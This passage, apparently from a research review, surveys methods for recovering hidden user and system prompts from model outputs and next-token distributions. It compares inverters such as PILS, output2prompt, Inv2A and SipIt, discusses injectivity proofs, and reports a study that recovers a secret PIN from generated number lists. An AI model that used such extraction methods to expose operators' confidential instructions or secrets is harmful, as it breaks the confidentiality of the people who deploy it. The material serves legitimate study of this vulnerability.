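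### Llama 3 and Qwen3

PILS recovers fewer prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer chat model, than from Llama 2 Chat. With 32 steps, it recovered 32.6% of familiar prompts from Llama 3.1 and 45.4% from Llama 2 Chat. The rates were 21.6% and 56.7% on Alpaca Code, and 5.1% and 9.9% on Anthropic HH.

Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and instruction-following makes inversion harder. They call these results preliminary and don't report scores for the base version of Llama 3.1, which would help test the idea. They also trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which may account for some of the difference.

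Generated text from Llama 3 also seems harder to invert than text from Llama 2. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, GPT-4o received four solved examples and guessed prompts from single replies. Its guesses had a BLEU of 29.5 for Llama 2 13B, 19.4 for Llama 3 8B and 15.3 for Qwen2 7B. A trained inverter might do worse on Llama 3 because it was trained on a different model, but GPT-4o had no special training on any of these models, so that can't explain its drop. The models differ in much more than their chat training, though, so this comparison doesn't confirm that chat training is the cause either.

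*PTP*, the newest comparison of base and chat models, suggests the opposite. It tested both versions of Qwen3-0.6B, using one reply to each of 100 ShareGPT prompts.

| Qwen3-0.6B version | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40.6 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| Chat | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |

The researchers conclude that instruction training seems to make inversion easier. The number of replies may explain why output2prompt's results on Llama 2 showed the opposite. If a base model repeats its prompt in 5% of replies, an inverter that sees only one reply gets the repeated text for one prompt in 20. For the other prompts, a chat model's direct answer may be a better clue than a base model's continuation, which can wander off the subject.

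How the researchers ran the chat model may also matter. In one example, the prompt asks for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for the Semilac brand. The chat model's output begins "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take", which sounds like the rest of the user's message, and only then answers. The researchers may have run the model without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, in which case it was behaving partly like a base model.

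Nobody appears to have published inversion scores for a model released in 2026.

### Synthetic and real system prompts

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of output2prompt for system prompts, using 25,000 synthetic system prompts and GPT-3.5's replies. They made four requests under each prompt, each for a list of 16 items, such as short sentences in which the model describes itself. This gave 64 short texts per prompt.

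| Test prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | BLEU, fine-tuned | Token F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPTs | 36.8 | 73.8 | – | – |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 2.1 | 28.8 | 14.7 | 47.9 |
| Real GPTs | 6.4 | 37.6 | 5.6 | 36.3 |

The synthetic prompts are easier to recover partly because they are so similar to one another. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them from one template, which asked for about 200 tokens and the opening "GPT Description:". An inverter can learn that style from the training prompts and reproduce it regardless of what the replies contain.

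Fine-tuning on 50 examples greatly improved recovery on Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts. Every prompt in that collection assigns the model a role, so a few dozen examples may be enough to teach an inverter the usual wording. On Real GPTs, recovery dropped slightly after fine-tuning, but the drop is well within the margin of error for a test of only 29 prompts.

The inverter also worked on synthetic system prompts given to models it hadn't trained on. BLEU was 36.7 for Mixtral 8x22B, 30.6 for Llama 3 70B, 20.2 for GPT-4 and 12.6 for Qwen1.5 110B, compared with 37.2 for GPT-3.5 in the same test. Llama 3's chat training evidently doesn't stop it from revealing a good deal about its instructions. But these prompts were mostly product descriptions, and the requests invited the model to describe the product.

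Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with output2prompt on the two collections of real prompts, using Llama 2 Chat as the target. PILS had trained on 32 steps of replies to ordinary instructions but received 64 steps in this test.

| Inverter | Awesome, BLEU | Awesome, token F1 | Real GPTs, BLEU | Real GPTs, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 2.7 | 25.3 | 6.3 | 32.2 |
| PILS | 7.7 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 34.1 |

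PILS was clearly better on the 103 test prompts from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts. On the 29 from Real GPTs, its lead in token F1 was smaller than the standard error. Fine-tuning on 50 prompts from each collection raised its token F1 to 50.7 on Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts and 43.7 on Real GPTs.

Nazir and colleagues gave PILS only the reply to "Who are you?", while output2prompt uses replies to the four requests for lists. PILS still did better than output2prompt, which suggests that the probabilities helped. But "Who are you?" may have suited these prompts better than the requests for lists, and the inverters were also trained on different prompts.

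### Results from Inv2A

Inv2A, which uses the target model to reconstruct the prompt, has the best published scores on synthetic system prompts to Llama 2 Chat. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested it on 500 prompts, with one reply to each of eight questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged that the true and reconstructed prompts would produce similar outputs.

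| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A | 24.3 | 53.3 | 0.4% | 94.2% |
| output2prompt | 21.3 | 49.9 | 0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o with four solved examples | 11.0 | 42.0 | 0% | 72.8% |
| L2T | 9.6 | 41.8 | 0% | 21.6% |
| Best jailbreak | 4.6 | 26.7 | 0% | 41.6% |

On user prompts, Inv2A had a BLEU of 41.8 from one reply, while output2prompt had 21.3 from eight texts. Zhang and colleagues report 36.8 for output2prompt on the same collection, but they used 64 texts, more training prompts and a different target model.

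L2T and GPT-4o have almost the same token F1, but far fewer of L2T's guesses count as similar. Many of L2T's matching tokens probably come from phrases that most of these system prompts share, such as "is designed to".

One of Inv2A's printed guesses was for a system prompt describing "Senior Companion", a chatbot for older people. The guess included the name, the intended users, the empathetic tone and the habit of reminiscing, but left out the reminders about appointments and medication, which are among the few specific tasks in the prompt.

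### Why system prompts are harder

Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to chat training that discourages models from revealing system messages. This may be part of the reason, but fine-tuning an inverter raised several of the scores considerably without changing the target model, so some of the difficulty must come from the inverters' lack of training on typical system prompts. PILS was trained on Instructions-2M, whose main source collections have average prompt lengths of 7 to 32 words.

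A system prompt also affects the output less directly than a user's prompt does. The model responds to what the user asks, and most of the hidden instructions in the system prompt may have no bearing on that response.

Suppose an airline's assistant has 20 instructions, on matters such as refunds, pets and tone, and each question has a 10% chance of involving any given instruction. The reply to one question then reflects about two instructions on average. Replies to eight questions reflect about 11 of the 20, since 20 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 11.4, and it takes dozens of questions to cover nearly all of them. Asking "Who are you?" may reveal the assistant's role immediately but never its policy on pets. Instructions that apply only under certain conditions are even harder to recover.

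The Inv2A paper gives a related explanation. System prompts are long and complex because they typically set several requirements at once, including the model's role, tone and range of knowledge.

Exact recovery becomes less likely as prompts get longer, even if accuracy per token stays the same. If an inverter has a 98% chance of getting each token right, it will rebuild 67% of 20-token prompts exactly but only 2% of 200-token prompts. An inverter can therefore recover most of the content of system prompts even if its exact match rate on them is near zero.

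### Inverters write prompts of the length they learned

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking GPT-3.5 to write shorter and longer synthetic system prompts. Output2prompt's guesses barely changed in length:

| Average prompt length (tokens) | Average guess length (tokens) | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 173 | 24.7 | 67.8 | 97.8 |
| 192 | 182 | 36.7 | 74.5 | 97.8 |
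| 277 | 191 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 97.7 |
| 433 | 204 | 14.0 | 61.8 | 97.4 |

The second row matches the training data and has the best scores. Output2prompt pads shorter prompts and condenses longer ones. It can write at most 256 tokens, so it couldn't have reproduced a 433-token prompt in full. Cosine similarity hardly changes, even though a guess of 204 tokens can contain at most 47% of such a prompt.

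Much of the drop in BLEU on the longest prompts comes from its penalty for short guesses, which multiplies the score by *e*^(1 − true length / guess length). For a prompt of 433 tokens and a guess of 204, the factor is about 0.33. Dividing the score of 14.0 by this factor gives 43, compared with about 39 for prompts of the usual length. This estimate is rough because it uses average lengths, and a longer prompt also contains more word sequences that a guess could match by chance. Still, it suggests that the text output2prompt did write was about as accurate for long prompts as for ordinary ones.

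Similarly, L2T's guesses are about the right length on familiar prompts but far too long on Anthropic HH, so it may extract little information about the true length from the distribution.

For user prompts, Inv2A's BLEU also tends to fall as prompts get longer. At around 120 words, output2prompt sometimes does better than Inv2A, but only about 16 of the 4,000 test prompts (0.4%) were that long. That is too few to show much about recovering long user prompts, such as a question with a document attached.

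Search methods also do worse on longer prompts, even though they have no learned bias toward a particular length. SODA showed this decline on random strings. Skapars and colleagues used SODA with several restarts to recover some natural passages of up to 17 tokens from TinyStories-33M, but a typical system prompt is far longer.

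## Do distributions hold details that inverters fail to recover?

Next-token distributions almost certainly hold details that inverters fail to recover. In exact arithmetic, two different prompts practically never produce the same distribution, so one distribution is in principle enough to identify its prompt. Methods that use a model's internal states can reconstruct prompts word for word, and an observer with the model's weights can find a secret number in text that never mentions it. But these methods either use more information than a single distribution provides or start with most of the prompt already known, so none of them recovers a long, unknown prompt from one distribution.

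### Room for the prompt

Llama 2's hidden state can hold about 68 times as many bits as are needed to identify a 64-token prompt, so lack of space doesn't explain the losses.

Very long prompts can exceed the hidden state's capacity. At 15 bits per token, its 65,536 bits can encode about 4,400 arbitrary tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden state of the same size but accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Encoding an arbitrary prompt of that length from its larger vocabulary would take about 2.2 million bits, so some prompts must share the same hidden state at 16-bit precision. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, though, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable.

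A hidden state can be large enough to encode a prompt without encoding it. For example, a model could compute the same hidden state for every question whose answer begins with "Paris."

### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* contains a proof that the map from a prompt to a transformer's hidden state at the last token is injective with probability one. The proof makes four main assumptions:

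- The model reads text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are smooth functions of its weights in a strict sense called real-analytic. The activation functions of all 18 models that the researchers surveyed qualify, including those of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3.
- The weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
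- Training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows the idea. Suppose one prompt gives the hidden state *w*² and another gives 3*w* − 2. These are equal only if *w* is exactly 1 or exactly 2, and a random number from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. The general proof works in the same way:

1. Take any two prompts and compute the squared distance between their hidden states. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights.
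2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it.
3. To rule out the first case, find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts first differ somewhere before the end, one attention head can copy the token at that position into the last state.
4. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.
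5. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a whole region of that space onto the thin set. Training therefore preserves the result.

Someone could still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

The proof gives no minimum distance between the states. If *w* is 1.001, the two states in the example are about 1.002 and 1.003, which both round to 1.00 at two decimal places.

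### Searching for collisions

The researchers also searched real models for collisions, where different prompts produce the same state. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code through several models, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.62, well above the collision threshold of 0.000001. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

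They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, they again found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs. But the prompts in each pair differed only in their last token, which has the most direct effect on the last state.

In another test, more relevant to lost details, the researchers ended 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", yet the states stayed well apart, with a minimum distance of 6.2 in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The states therefore kept traces of the passages even though the passages had no effect on the model's answer.

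Even so, two random passages differ in dozens of words, while a prompt and a reconstruction that misses only a surname differ in one. In the synonym-swap experiment by Morris and colleagues, which is closer to that case, the distributions still differed slightly many tokens after the changed word.

### From the hidden state to the distribution

Someone who sees only the distribution needs one more result, because different hidden states can sometimes produce the same probabilities. This could happen in two ways.

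First, most models rescale the last state before multiplying it by the output matrix. If this step divided each state by its overall size, the states (2, 1) and (4, 2) would become identical.

Second, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax function's output. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with matrix rows (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2, 5) would add 4 to every logit and leave the distribution unchanged, so the hidden state's second number couldn't be recovered from the distribution. This can't happen if the differences between rows cover every direction of the hidden state, which is the same condition that PILS needs for its lossless compression.

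In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the injectivity proof to the next-token distribution, including the rescaling step. They show that, under the same assumptions as before, two different prompts have different next-token distributions with probability one. The proof again needs only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which they get by choosing an output matrix that gives each prompt a different most likely token.

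### What rounding can erase

These proofs apply to real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store rounded weights, for which "probability zero" no longer has its strict meaning. von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the theory doesn't cover low-precision training or common practices such as gradient clipping.

von Strauss also derives a rule for how much rounding is safe. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each number by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector of *d* numbers by at most √*d* × δ/2. Two states can't merge if each moves less than half the distance between them. Rounding is therefore safe if δ is smaller than the minimum distance divided by √*d*. For Llama 3.1 8B, √4,096 is 64, so the step has to be less than 1/64 of the minimum distance.

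To test this, von Strauss drew prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, recorded hidden states from Llama and Qwen models, and rounded them. No prompts collided at the original 16 bits or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

At 4 bits per number, a state can still hold 16,384 bits, nearly twice what any 512-token prompt needs, so space wasn't the problem there either. But von Strauss used a single scale for each layer, set by its largest value. A few extreme values can make the steps so coarse that most of the other numbers round to the same few levels.

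Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its states, because a model with rounded weights still computes its states at higher precision. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A small difference can survive rounding if it is spread over many numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, so a logit that rises from 5.001 to 5.002 is stored as 5 both times. But a rise of 0.001 has about a 3% chance of crossing the boundary where rounding switches from one stored value to the next, so if 32,000 logits in that range all rose by that much, about 1,000 of the stored values would change.

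An observer can use such small changes only if nothing else causes similar ones. On a commercial service, other customers' requests in the same batch can also shift the values. Longer prompts add to the difficulty, since von Strauss found that, for the pairs of prompts hardest to tell apart, the state moved less per changed token as prompts grew longer.

### How SipIt rebuilds a prompt exactly

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* also introduces an algorithm called SipIt, which rebuilds prompts from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of the prompt in one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover them one at a time:

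1. Try different first tokens until one produces the recorded state at the first position.
2. Keep that token, and try different second tokens until one produces the recorded state at the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Searching for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,257, or about a million, trials, while trying whole prompts could take about 10⁹⁴. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

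SipIt rebuilt all 100 test prompts to GPT-2 exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. SipIt also rebuilt every test prompt to the Llama and Mistral models, even when those models had 4-bit weights.

A next-token distribution corresponds to only the last of the states that SipIt uses. An observer who has only that state can't check the prompt's tokens one at a time, because the state depends on all of them. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10²⁸⁸ different 64-token prompts. The distributions that PILS collects from later steps don't solve this problem, since each of them also depends on the whole prompt. The researchers leave recovery from only the last state to future work.

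SODA, a method by Skapars and colleagues, searches for all the tokens at once. From one GPT-2 distribution, it rebuilt nearly all random four-token strings but almost no ten-token strings.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes strict mathematical invertibility from a practical kind, in which a model counts as invertible on a given set of inputs if someone can find a method to invert it. SipIt is such a method for short prompts when the full set of hidden states is available, but nobody has published one for recovering a long prompt from a single distribution.

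### When "the" is harder to recover than a name

L2T recovers common phrases easily but usually loses surnames, and a different method can have the opposite problem. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a method related to SipIt on the smallest GPT-2, using the last layer's hidden states at every position.

Their method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of a token's embedding and adjusts it step by step until the model produces nearly the right hidden state. It only then tests the real tokens closest to that vector, in order of distance. If none of them reproduces the state, it picks the closest one.

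| Adjustment steps | Nearby tokens available for testing | Exact match, 10-token prompts from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

SipIt rebuilt all 100 prompts in the comparison, while this method rebuilt 73 with its middle setting and 96 with its most thorough one. The states therefore held enough information to recover every token, so this method's failures came from its search.

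With the middle setting, the tokens the method got wrong most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of very common words lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector leads to the wrong word. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits lie farther from their neighbors, and the method recovered these tokens more reliably.

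The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The researchers report the number of errors for each word, not the error rate, and "the" has more chances to fail than a rare name. Many errors also followed from earlier ones, because one wrong token changes the model's states at every later position. The roughly 150 failed prompts contained 542 wrong tokens, an average of more than three each.

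Despite those doubts, the results show that a detail can be hard for one method to recover and easy for another. L2T scores low on surnames partly because training biased it toward common text, and a method that compares candidate tokens with hidden states doesn't have that bias.

### Finding a PIN in lists of random numbers

The PIN study by Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues shows that details of a prompt can survive even in unrelated text. An observer who had Qwen3-8B's weights and about 20 lists of random numbers it had generated could often find the PIN in its system prompt by checking which PIN made the lists most likely.

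A single list gives only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many lists. If each list were 1.6 times as likely under the true PIN as under a rival, 20 lists would favour the true PIN by 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000 to 1.

Scoring all 10,000 PINs on 20 lists would take 200,000 runs of the model for each secret, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used a search that narrowed the choice to about 300 candidates. The true PIN ranked first for 24 of 50 test PINs, in the top five for 36 and in the top ten for 42. In four of the other eight cases, the search had discarded the true PIN before the final scoring, so scoring all 10,000 might do better.

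The researchers filtered out lists with near-copies of the PIN to show that the result doesn't depend on them. A real attacker couldn't do this without already knowing the PIN.

### When the PIN disappears

In further tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an observer given one list had to choose the right PIN from a few options, including no PIN.

| Test | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ten random even numbers | 77.2% | 20.0% |
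| Qwen3-8B, numbers from 1 to 10 only | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with a warning that its output will be audited for leaks | 44.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, more PINs to choose from | 68.6% | 14.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, same choices | 59.1% | 14.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B, same choices | 44.3% | 14.3% |

When the model could use only the numbers from 1 to 10, it wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy fell to chance. Even so, if the injectivity results hold for Qwen, the next-token distributions behind these lists still differed slightly from one PIN to another. An observer who could see the distributions might have been able to tell the PINs apart, though Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test this.

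In the last three rows, each model scored its own lists. When Phi or OLMo scored Qwen's lists, accuracy fell well below 68.6%. An observer therefore needs the weights of the model that wrote the lists. L2T has a similar requirement, since it needs training examples from its target.

Picking out the right PIN from all 10,000 possibilities was also harder with the other two models. In tests of six PINs per model, the method identified one from Phi's lists and none from OLMo's.

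The PIN is much easier to read from hidden states than from lists. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen's hidden states at the first generated token for 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. The best probe for the first digit was right 97.8% of the time, and the best probes for the four positions averaged about 80%. If their errors were independent, these probes would get all four digits right about 40% of the time. Probes trained on states from prompts without a password were right 4.2% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled digits were right 13.5% of the time.

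These are the best results from any layer of the model, not necessarily the last, so they don't show how clearly the PIN appears in the distribution.

### How a PIN could affect other numbers

One possible mechanism is token entanglement, in which the probabilities of seemingly unrelated tokens rise and fall together. Zur and colleagues described it in a 2025 blog post, *It's Owl in the Numbers*, as an explanation for subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picks up the trait. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the post identifies entangled tokens and argues that the entanglement helps pass on the trait.

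Some links of this kind are unavoidable, because a model has far more tokens than numbers in its hidden state and can't set every logit independently. In an invented example, a PIN that contains a 7 moves the hidden state by 0.2 in the direction of the row for "7":

| Token | Matrix row | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (1, 0) | +0.20 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.12 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.9) | −0.10 |

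The model becomes more likely to write 3 and less likely to write 5, although neither digit is in the PIN. Someone who knows the weights can predict this pattern and look for it in the lists.

Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test whether entanglement explains their results, and partial copying is a simpler possible explanation. If the PIN is 8675, their filter removes 8670 but keeps 8612, which has the same first two digits. A slight tendency to reuse pairs of digits from the prompt could then reveal the PIN over 20 lists. We might expect other models to share that tendency, so the poor results with Phi and OLMo as scorers are some evidence against this explanation. A filter that also removed numbers matching the PIN in two positions would be a better test.

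### From a known format to an unknown prompt

Recovering a PIN is much easier than rebuilding an ordinary prompt. The observer has the model's weights, knows every word of the system prompt except the PIN, and knows that the PIN has four digits. That leaves 10,000 options, or 13.3 bits, compared with up to 958 bits for a 64-token prompt. If the whole prompt is unknown, the observer can still score any guess but can't list every possible prompt.

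The same approach could show whether the distributions still hold the surnames that L2T failed to recover. An observer with Llama 2's weights could keep the rest of a prompt fixed, insert thousands of surnames in turn and compare each resulting distribution with the observed one. The true surname would match, and if no other surname did at the available precision, the distribution would be enough to identify the name.

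Hu and colleagues tried to recover whole system prompts from lists of numbers. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal and collected 10,000 lists from it. They prove that unlimited, unfiltered lists sampled at a temperature of 1 would identify the prompt, provided that different prompts give different distributions, because no other system prompt would make the lists as likely on average. One reply may fit many prompts, but enough varied replies narrow the choice to one.

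Finding that prompt is the hard part. Their method, SALVE, works in three stages:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 vectors that don't have to match any real tokens, and adjust them until the model is as likely as possible to write the lists.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. Build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the lists most likely.

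SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, five for each of four animals, but the wording differed from the original. The original prompt about cats used short sentences such as "You love cats", while SALVE's version described an enthusiastic, knowledgeable assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after seeing sample lists and the scores of earlier attempts, never named the animal.

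Scores from Hu and colleagues show that the lists held more detail than SALVE recovered. Each score is the model's average surprisal on the lists under a given prompt, so a lower score means a better fit.

| System prompt | Average surprise | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – |
| Best-fitting method that produced gibberish | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
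| The true prompt | 0.410 | – |

SALVE's prompts achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the true prompt gives over no prompt. Over 1,000 tokens, the remaining gap of 0.027 per token adds up to a factor of *e*²⁷, or more than 100 billion to 1, in favour of the true prompt. The lists therefore contained strong evidence against SALVE's version, but the search failed to find the prompt that fit them better.
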